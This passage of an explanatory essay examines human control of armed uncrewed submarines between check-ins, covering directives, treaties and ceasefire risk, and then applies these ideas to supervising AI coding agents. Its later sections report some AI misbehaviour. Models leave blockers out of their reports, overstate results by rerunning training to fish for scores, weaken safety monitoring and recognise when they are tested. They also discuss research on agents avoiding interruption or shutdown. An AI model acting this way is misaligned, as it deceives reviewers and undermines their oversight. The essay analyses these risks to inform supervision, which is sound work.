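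The publicly reported approval came much earlier. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) reports that the US Navy's rapid capabilities office approved the project in February. This approval covered running a trial and did not authorize firing a weapon.

Operators in Australia controlled Excalibur in a separate trial in July 2025, but the Royal Navy did not say what link they used, how often they could reach the vehicle or how long their orders took. Nobody has shown in public that a person on the other side of the world can stop an armed Excalibur. The UK government describes the vehicle as a testbed for military payloads and missions, so a vehicle in service might be controlled quite differently.

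Ghost Shark is closer to service. The American company Anduril developed it with the Royal Australian Navy. According to Rafidiarimanda, Australia plans to spend up to A$1.7 billion on a fleet. When the government announced the purchase in September 2025, it listed surveillance and strike among the vehicle's roles. It has not published who would authorise an attack, what weapons the vehicle would carry, how long it goes between contacts or what it does if it receives no message.

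The American programme is CAMP, the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, runs it to find large vehicles that can carry payloads over long distances. The office can authorise a prototype. The programme's public outline does not specify who could authorise an attack or over what communications link.

A separate project, CUTLASS, will continue the torpedo work with Anduril's Dive-XL, which is closely related to Ghost Shark. The project will study "command and control architectures", among other things, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The partners therefore showed that a vehicle could launch the torpedo before they had settled, at least in public, how people would command it. They have some reason to hurry, since Ukraine has already used an armed underwater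 drone against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea.

### Four tests for an armed vehicle

Navies have good reasons to keep contact times secret, but an inspector, a minister or a parliamentary committee could see them in private. To judge how much control the check-ins give, they would need to establish the following.

| Test | What to ask for | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person stop it before it does harm? | The longest time from a decision ashore to a locked weapon | An average, or a figure that assumes every call succeeds |
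| How old is the information behind the order? | The time of the last intelligence report, and the latest time the vehicle may act on it | A time for the order but none for the intelligence |
| What may it do in the gap? | The exact list of targets, areas and numbers of weapons | "Mission as briefed" |
| Does permission expire? | Separate expiry times for the voyage and for the use of weapons | One permission that covers both |

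The stopping test is the hardest to pass once a torpedo is in the water. The US Navy says only that a Mk 48 travels faster than 28 knots. At 28 knots, it would cover five nautical miles in under 11 minutes. A person could intervene in that time only if they were already in contact with the vehicle, because the control delay of an ordinary check-in is far too long.

The age of the information in an order is easy to underestimate, because the timestamp shows only when the order was sent. Suppose a pilot sends a target position that is already two hours old, and the vehicle dives on receiving it and attacks 20 hours later. The position is then 22 hours old, and a ship travelling at 15 knots could be 330 nautical miles away from it. The vehicle's sonar can make up for some of this by finding the ship again, but it can't detect whether the ship's government has since agreed to stop fighting.

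An armed vehicle needs separate authorisation limits for its voyage and its weapons. It could be allowed to stay at sea for thirty days but to use a weapon only in the first six hours after each check-in. If one date covers both, anyone who extends the voyage also extends the permission to attack, perhaps without thinking about it.

### One hour for a drifting mine

Diplomats dealt with a simpler version of this problem in 1907. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War had sunk neutral ships, many of them Chinese, and the mines remained dangerous after the war ended. In the State Department's published text, Hague Convention VIII forbids navies to lay unanchored automatic contact mines unless the mines become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to ...".

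The convention treats anchored mines more leniently because they stay where they are laid, but they must become harmless if they break loose. Countries also promise to do their utmost to disarm them "within a limited time", and to announce the danger zones if the mines "cease to be under surveillance". The same article that limits drifting mines bans torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark", with no exception for those launched by uncrewed vehicles.

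The one-hour rule doesn't bind an XLUUV, which is not a contact mine. The legal history *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the treaty strictly covers only automatic contact mines, not modern mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise, and that it has never strictly applied in any war. But the treaty has influenced the customary law on sea mines, which binds countries whether or not they signed the treaty.

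The rule is still a useful comparison because it sets a time limit and specifies when that limit starts to run. A mine drifting at half a knot travels half a nautical mile in its permitted hour, while an XLUUV at three knots travels 72 nautical miles in a day. If a person ceases to control the vehicle when it dives, a vehicle that stays armed through a 24-hour gap exceeds the mine's limit by 23 hours. If a planned check-in counts as control, the limit does not start to run as long as the vehicle checks in on schedule. Most of the current argument is about which reading is right.

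### The American directive

The Department of Defense's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the original 2012 version. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest the department has published.

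The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

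The 2012 version stated explicitly that if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms could not select and engage targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The definition in the 2023 version leads to the same result, since losing contact does not change which ships an operator has selected.

This rule helps prevent a vehicle from selecting its own targets when it cannot reach an operator between check-ins, but it does not stop the vehicle from acting on an old selection. If an operator selects a warship on Monday and the vehicle sinks it on Tuesday, the vehicle has complied with the rule, whatever happened in between. It is also unclear whether a planned silence counts as lost communications, because nobody expects an XLUUV to have a link while it is under water.

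The directive's 2023 text also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended, or else to break off or get further instructions. If the operator intended six hours, the vehicle may not continue for twelve without further instructions. But the directive sets no maximum time, so an operator who intended thirty days has also complied.

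A vehicle's category matters a great deal because fully autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the categories. The category is open to dispute when, for instance, an operator permits a vehicle to attack "any submarine in this area". A navy could say the operator has selected a specific group of submarines, while a critic could answer that the operator has selected only an area and left the vehicle to choose the submarine.

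Congress may put parts of the directive into law. The defence bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would make the department report incidents involving autonomous weapons, which would give outsiders some evidence for the first time. The bill also refers to human judgment but does not specify what it would consist of, so it is unclear whether judgment exercised at an underwater vehicle's check-in would still count the next day.

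### The texts in Geneva

Governments have discussed the same subject at the United Nations for 13 years without agreeing even on a definition. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, but the conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

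In a 2023 report adopted by consensus, the experts said that countries should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the "duration, geographical scope, and scale of the operation of the weapon system". Drafts from 2025 kept these limits, listed self-deactivation among the ways to apply them, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

That language is weak here because almost any navy could accept it. It specifies no number of hours or square miles, so a commander could call a month an appropriate duration for a slow vehicle in an empty sea without contradicting it.

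In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, asked for firmer requirements that combined limits on duration and area with human supervision allowing "timely intervention and deactivation". Under that standard, a 24-hour gap looks very hard to defend for a vehicle that can attack throughout. A limit on duration sets when the vehicle must stop by itself, whereas the ability to intervene determines when someone else can stop it. A vehicle can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

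### The case for limits set in advance

Supporters of advance limits point out that every weapon acts after someone has decided to use it. A subsonic cruise missile sent 1,500 kilometres spends well over an hour in the air. Anchored mines can stay in place for months before they explode. For a century, crewed submarines have patrolled under orders written days before, with instructions not to transmit. Supporters argue that if control required a live link at the moment of attack, navies would have been fighting without control for as long as they have had submarines.

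On this view, control depends on how much the person decided. Suppose an operator permits one torpedo, against one class of warship, inside a box 30 miles square, before 18:00, and only if the vehicle's sonar matches the ship's recorded sound. If any condition fails, the vehicle does not fire. The operator has decided far more than an officer who lays a minefield. Software can apply such conditions more consistently than a tired crew, and an investigator can read them afterwards.

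At each check-in, a named person reviews what the vehicle did, compares it with the latest intelligence and either extends the permission or lets it lapse. That person is accountable for the decision. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the American directive already requires people who authorise or operate such weapons to act "with appropriate care" and under the law of war.

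A live link could also make matters worse. The vehicle would have to expose an antenna or make a sound just before attacking. An enemy could jam the link or try to forge an order to fire. The person asked to approve the attack might see only a few hundred bytes of summary and have a minute to answer. Approval under those conditions would satisfy a rule about human presence, but an officer who spent an afternoon setting the vehicle's limits beforehand may have exercised more judgment.

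### The case for control at the moment of attack

Opponents answer that limits describe only a kind of ship, so a torpedo could hit a ship that fits them but should not be attacked. The ship may have surrendered or stopped to pick up survivors since the operator approved the list, or it may be a neutral vessel with the same engines. Under the *San Remo Manual* (1994), a widely used statement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, an attacker should cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the losses to civilians would be excessive. To do so, a person or a system must be able to recognize that the losses would be excessive.

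The comparison with older weapons is weaker than it looks. A person picked the cruise missile's target before launch. A crewed submarine may be out of touch with its headquarters, but the people aboard can look through a periscope and decide not to fire. A minefield stays in one place, and its owner is supposed to warn shipping. An XLUUV hunting within a box has none of these safeguards. It moves, nobody has announced where it is, and its software picks the ship after its last contact with a human.

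Renewing permission at scheduled check-ins does not ensure that a pilot can control an attack, because the attack's timing depends on the enemy's movements rather than the schedule. A pilot who renews permission every day for a month makes thirty decisions, perhaps all of them careful, without seeing the ship that the vehicle eventually sinks. Control ordinarily means being able to change the outcome. Naming the pilot afterwards establishes who is to blame, but not that the pilot had this ability.

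Kirsten Gillibrand, a US senator behind some of the provisions in the defence bill, argued in a statement that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm", NOTUS reports. Supporters of advance limits could reply that people used their consciences when they set the limits. Opponents would say that a person has to consider the specific attack. Approving a category of targets in the morning is a decision about risk, and most people would feel that it differs from deciding to sink a ship with 200 people aboard.

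This side's principle, if applied consistently, would also rule out many mines that navies regard as lawful. Some of its supporters would welcome that. Others could object only to weapons that move and search, but they would then have to explain why a fixed mine that kills the wrong crew is under better control.

### A ceasefire one hour into the gap

Suppose an armed vehicle that goes 24 hours between check-ins dives at noon, and the two sides declare a ceasefire at 13:00, effective immediately. No order can reach the vehicle until noon the next day, so for 23 hours it could attack ships that its government has promised to leave alone.

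Most of the limits on the operator's list do not help after a ceasefire. The warship is still the right class and inside the box, and its engines still sound the same. Those limits protect against misidentifying the ship. The ceasefire changes whether anyone may attack it, and information about that change is available only ashore. The time limit is the only advance limit that can prevent the attack.

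Suppose that once every ten days, on average, the vehicle meets a ship it would attack, and that these meetings are equally likely at any hour. The chance of at least one such meeting in *h* hours is 1 − e^(−*h*/240).

| Rule for using the weapon | Hours at risk after the ceasefire | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed throughout the gap | 23 | 9% |
| Allowed for 6 hours after each check-in | 5 | 2% |
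| Allowed throughout, but the vehicle listens for a broadcast recall every 4 hours | 3 | 1% |
| Allowed for 1 hour after each check-in | 0 | 0 |
| Allowed only with a live link and a person's approval | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the broadcast gets through the first time. If the vehicle misses it, the period at risk grows to seven hours. The last row assumes that the person approving the attack has heard about the ceasefire.

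Advance limits with daily renewal therefore fail this test if permission to attack lasts as long as the gap between check-ins, and come close to passing if permission is much shorter. Shorter permission also makes the vehicle less effective, because if it may fire for only six hours in every 24, enemy ships can pass it safely for the other 18. The navy could keep the vehicle armed throughout by shortening the gap to six hours, but the vehicle would then surface four times as often and run a higher risk of detection.

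Requiring a live link gives people control over attacks, but it has a different drawback. A vehicle can't attack if its link fails or is jammed. In a war, that might make it nearly useless against a capable enemy, although this kind of failure doesn't sink ships.

Governments can also reduce the risk by leaving time between signing a ceasefire and starting it. The Korean War armistice, signed on 27 July 1953, took effect twelve hours later. The same delay here would cut the period at risk from 23 hours to 11. A government that knows its longest gap between check-ins could insist on that much notice in any ceasefire it negotiates, if the other side is willing to continue fighting for another day and the government is willing to reveal the length of the gap.

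On 4 May 1945 the German navy ordered its U-boats to stop attacking. On the night of 7 May, *U-2336* sank two merchant ships off the east coast of Scotland, killing nine people. Its commander, Emil Klusmeier, said he had not received the order. Having a crew aboard did not prevent the attack, because the information they needed was ashore. The Allies also could not tell whether the order had arrived late or been disobeyed, and in a fragile ceasefire that uncertainty could restart the fighting.

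A long gap between check-ins is much easier to justify if the operator separates permission to travel from permission to attack. The vehicle can stay submerged for a day or a week, with its weapons locked after about the first hour. Navies will probably not accept this restriction, since much of what they want from these vehicles is the ability to stay armed and unseen.

### B-59, October 1962

The best-known case of a submarine in danger of acting on old information involved a crewed vessel. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American warships found one of them, *B-59*, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow a few days before, but the submarine commanders later said they were never told.

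By then the crew had been out of contact with Moscow for some time, the battery was low, and temperatures in parts of the hull were above 45°C. According to Vadim Orlov, who led a team of radio specialists aboard, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Orlov recalled that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, helped calm Savitsky down. The submarine surfaced without firing the torpedo.

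Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. Arkhipov's own 1997 account places the dangerous moment later, after *B-59* had surfaced and American aircraft were flying over it and firing close by. The commanders' memories of their instructions also conflict. *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Savranskaya, 2005) describes recollections of spoken guidance that seemed to allow nuclear torpedoes if an attack holed the hull, although the formal rules required an order from Moscow. The evidence therefore does not firmly support the popular story that Arkhipov alone cast the deciding vote.

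The accounts at least agree that the crew did not know what the explosions meant, could not ask, and had a weapon that could have started a nuclear war. Both governments wanted to avoid one, but for some hours neither could tell the crew so.

Both sides of the argument can cite this case. If Orlov is right, Arkhipov prevented a catastrophe, and an uncrewed vehicle would have had no one aboard to do the same. But the crew were also subject to heat, exhaustion and the fear of dying, which an uncrewed vehicle would not have felt. A vehicle with its weapon locked until an order arrived would not have fired, however many charges exploded around it.

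Because an XLUUV has no crew, its owner can also forbid it to shoot back under any circumstances during a gap between check-ins. If the rule turns out to be too cautious, the owner loses a machine, but nobody dies. Savitsky lacked this option because he was responsible for the lives of his crew, and might reasonably have thought that holding fire would kill them.

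## Check-ins as a way to supervise software agents

Someone who leaves an AI agent to work alone faces some of the same choices as the owner of an XLUUV. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, with tools that let it take actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. It may work for hours while nobody is watching. Its user has to decide beforehand what it is allowed to do, and what should happen if it needs an answer and nobody is there.

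### One night with a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent at 18:00 to replace an outdated payments library throughout a company's software, goes home, and comes back at 09:00. The terms used for underwater vehicles apply to this example as follows.

| Term | With the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Check-in | The developer reads the agent's report and can send instructions |
| Window | The time the developer gives to this, perhaps 20 minutes from 09:00 |
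| Gap | The 15 hours when the developer is away |
| Control delay | If the agent deletes the wrong folder at 19:00, the 14 hours or more until it acts on a correction |
| Retasking | Telling it to leave the refunds code alone |
| Recall | Ending the run and restoring the old version |
| Default behaviour | What it does with a question that nobody answers |
| Authorisation limit | The hours, actions or money it may use before someone renews its permission |

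The agent's default behaviour can determine whether it gets any useful work done overnight. At 18:40 the agent discovers that the new library rounds prices differently from the old one. If it stops to ask which rule to keep, it does nothing for 14 hours and 20 minutes. If it guesses wrong, the developer may have to throw away everything it built on the guess. A better default is often to leave the question for the morning and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, but the agent then has to judge correctly which work that is.

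### How long agents run alone

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and other agents built on its models. It measures a "turn", which lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. However, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users brought different work.

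The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were only part of the reason, and that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks. The Rutgers glider team similarly lengthened the time between calls from 30 minutes to several hours with much the same vehicle.

The length of a turn is an imperfect measure of the gap between check-ins, though, because a developer can watch all of a 45-minute turn or never read the result of a 45-second one.

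Research trials have left agents alone for far longer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents had trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working and strayed from their instructions. A person checking in once a day might have noticed either problem, but the trials did not test that.

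### Approving, watching and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic takes the two trends together to mean that people change how they supervise, from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start, since those who distrusted it could have quit long before.

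Many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

The agent also starts some check-ins itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of the reasons it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval before acting. These check-ins are useful if the agent is unsure in the cases where it is wrong. An agent that is wrong but confident will not stop, just as a vehicle that surfaces only when its estimated error is large will stay down if the estimate is too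 low.

Outside Claude Code, people seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks than on simple ones. A human was involved in 87% of agents' actions on very simple tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

From these findings, Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would add "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agents that such rules would slow down. More importantly, the study recorded what people did but did not measure the harm that each style of supervision let through, and it did not randomly assign users to frequent or occasional reviews. A planner choosing between a review every hour and one every evening would need a randomized experiment with similar tasks in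 both groups and a count of the errors that reached customers.

The figures also date from a time when people sat at their computers for much of the work. In a later analysis covering October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's study of turns included only interactive sessions, so it can't show how often anyone checks an agent that runs unattended every night.

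### Attention instead of seawater

If a Seaglider pilot misses a window, more than nine hours can pass between a fault and the arrival of the correction, however urgent the order. By contrast, the developer's corrections to the coding agent are delayed because the developer is asleep. The agent runs on a computer with a network connection, so the developer, if awake, could read its actions as they happen, type a new instruction or end the run from a phone.

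Other software can monitor an agent between check-ins. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever the model used tools for outside customers. The monitoring took significant computing power. Fast Company Middle East reports that the checks can stop activity that may be unauthorised, but sometimes also pause legitimate work.

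Even rare false alarms add up over a night. Suppose an agent acts once every five seconds for 15 hours, or 10,800 times, and the monitor wrongly pauses one action in 10,000. The chance of at least one false pause before morning is then about two in three. If a person has to clear each pause, the agent may spend most of the night idle, and its owner will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. A second person on call would shorten the pause, for the same reason that the US Naval Oceanographic Office keeps glider pilots on duty all night.

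Software agents can also misinterpret new instructions, a problem with no close parallel in underwater vehicles. An agent has to interpret a sentence, while a glider that collects a new waypoint file only replaces one list of numbers with another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a completely new goal, whereas Astra adjusts its work as asked. If a developer had typed "skip the refunds code" to one of the earlier models, it might have abandoned the rest of the task as well.

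Developers can freely choose the gap between a software agent's check-ins because it has no physical constraints. The formula for the cheapest gap still applies if the cost of a reviewer's time replaces the cost of surfacing, but someone still has to assign a cost to delay.

### What fits into an hour

A glider travels about 900 metres in an hour, so a pilot who hears nothing for an hour has missed very little. A coding agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions in that time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of nearly a million were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same percentage applied to this coding agent, it would take almost six irreversible actions an hour and 86 in a night.

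Real agents will differ greatly from this average. One that only edits files on a private copy of the code might take no irreversible actions, while one that answers customers might take hundreds. This makes hours a poor unit for an agent's authorisation limit. Hours and dives are reasonable measures of how much can go wrong with a glider, because its speed is limited. An agent can also start copies of itself, and ten copies can do ten hours of work under a one-hour limit. A limit on the total number of emails sent, files deleted or dollars spent, counted across all copies, restrains the agent much better.

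Agents have one large advantage over vehicles. Nobody can undo a submerged vehicle's collision or recover a torpedo it has fired, but software can hold back much of an agent's work until somebody has reviewed it. The developer can have the agent make its changes on a separate copy overnight, review them in the morning and discard them all without any customer noticing.

### Reports that the agent writes itself

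A glider's status report consists mostly of sensor readings, which can mislead the pilot if a sensor is faulty. An agent usually writes its own summary of what it did and, unlike a glider, chooses which results to mention. The reviewer may read little besides that summary.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that, in two tests, the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

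OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". An omission alone doesn't establish that a model was trying to deceive anyone, but it may mislead a reviewer just as much. Suppose the file of test payments is missing, and the coding agent skips the 40 tests that need it. The agent could truthfully report that every test it ran had passed. A developer with 20 minutes to spare would probably approve the new library, and customers would then encounter any bugs that the skipped tests would have caught.

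The scores may also make the models look better than they are. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that such tests are likely to become more misleading over time, so a model whose score has not changed may be doing worse.

A trial by the research group Epoch AI shows how much a summary can differ from the work it describes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Human researchers had recently found one, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

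Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest scores. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both also overstated how original their methods were.

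Owen and Bye could tell this from the transcripts of the models' work, in which Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". They are unsure whether to call this cheating or confusion. Two models on one task are too few to establish how common the behavior is, but the trial is strong evidence that a reviewer who reads only the summary can miss something obvious in the full record.

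An agent may also change how it is supervised. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Learning from interruptions

Researchers had asked much earlier whether a machine would come to resist being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong considered a robot that learns from rewards. It can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and its owner values the outdoor work more. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it inside.

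Suppose a day outdoors earns 10 points and a day indoors earns 6, but rain interrupts half the outdoor days and those earn nothing. The robot then averages 5 points outdoors, so a simple learner will come to prefer staying inside. The owner wanted to keep the robot dry but accidentally taught it to avoid the more valuable job.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. Q-learning values an action by the best thing the robot could do next, even if a person then forces it to do something else. Sarsa, another common method, uses the forced action in its estimate, so it needs a modification. The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so the probability of interruption can approach 100% only slowly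 and can't reach it while the robot is still learning.

A learner that ignores interruptions has no incentive to prevent them, but it also has no incentive to protect the stop button and might disable it by accident while doing something else. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee can also fail when several agents learn together. When a person stops one robot, the others may learn from its changed behaviour. They can avoid this if they detect the interruption and discard what they observed during it.

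A single interruption probably teaches a coding agent nothing, so the danger comes mostly from later training. If the developer trains the next model on records of past tasks and scores every interrupted task as a failure, that model could learn to finish before anyone checks, or to avoid mentioning whatever makes people interrupt.

### Waiting for a person's decision

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when a robot that is trying to do what a person wants would leave its off switch alone. The robot has a plan but is unsure of the plan's value to the person, *U*. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones, the expected value of waiting is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than that of acting immediately or switching off.

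Suppose the plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of doing damage worth 20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person will prevent the damage.

The advantage of waiting depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgment. If the person decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, so the robot should wait unless the person is wrong more than 46% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure the plan is good, acting alone becomes better once the person is wrong just over 2% of the time.

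A long gap between check-ins weakens the advantage in the same way. If waiting until morning lowers the payoff by 3, the uncertain robot should still wait, since 7 − 3 is more than 1. The confident robot gains only 0.2 from a perfect reviewer, so almost any delay would outweigh the benefit. The model therefore gives the least protection when a robot is confident but wrong and its supervisor is asleep.

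Later work found further conditions. Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programmer's mistake in describing what people value can remove the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems that obey such commands even if only one small, carefully checked part works properly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that knows things the person does not. Even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot shares their goals, the best strategy sometimes has the robot avoid being switched off. Giving the person and the robot a limited way to communicate can make the robot defer less. Sven Neth (2025) argued in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine may not value learning people's preferences, or may not learn them by waiting.

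Garber and colleagues' version is closest to the developer's situation at 09:00, when she knows only what the agent and its logs have recorded. All these models also assume a machine that calculates what best serves a definite goal. Coding agents built on language models may not work that way, so neither the reassuring nor the worrying results apply to them directly.

### What carries over from the vehicles

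An expiring permission is as useful for a software agent as for a Seaglider, which stops diving when it reaches $N_DIVES, but the agent shouldn't keep track of its own limit. A developer can give it a password or access key that the company's servers will stop accepting at a set time, such as 22:00. The servers will enforce this limit even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions, and the arrangement is close to the small, checked part that Carey recommended. The developer also has to look for jobs the agent has already scheduled, because those may run under a different key after the agent's own has expired.

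Stopping immediately is sometimes unsafe. If the key expires when the agent has converted half of a customer database to a new format, the company's software may not be able to read either half reliably. As with a glider under ice, it is better for the agent to reach a safe point before it stops. It can be told to finish or reverse its current step, start nothing new and then wait. A second, later deadline cuts it off regardless of its progress.

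The developer needs a record of the night's work that the agent did not write and can't edit. The servers the agent uses can log every command, file change and outgoing message. Reading all 10,800 entries is impractical, and a random sample would probably miss a rare problem. If only one entry is harmful, a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of including it. Sorting the log by type works better. The developer could read the 86 irreversible actions in less than an hour and a half, at a minute each, and a count of skipped tests would have revealed the missing payments file.

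The reviewer also needs enough time, which is easier to arrange for software than at sea. The agent's changes can wait indefinitely in a separate copy, much as a vehicle can wait in a cabled dock. But the developer has other work. If the agent has changed 4,000 lines and a careful reader gets through 400 an hour, the review will take ten hours, and a developer with only an hour and a half will either skim the changes or rely on the summary. The developer could instead limit the agent to 600 lines a night, which can be read carefully in an hour and a half before the agent starts again.
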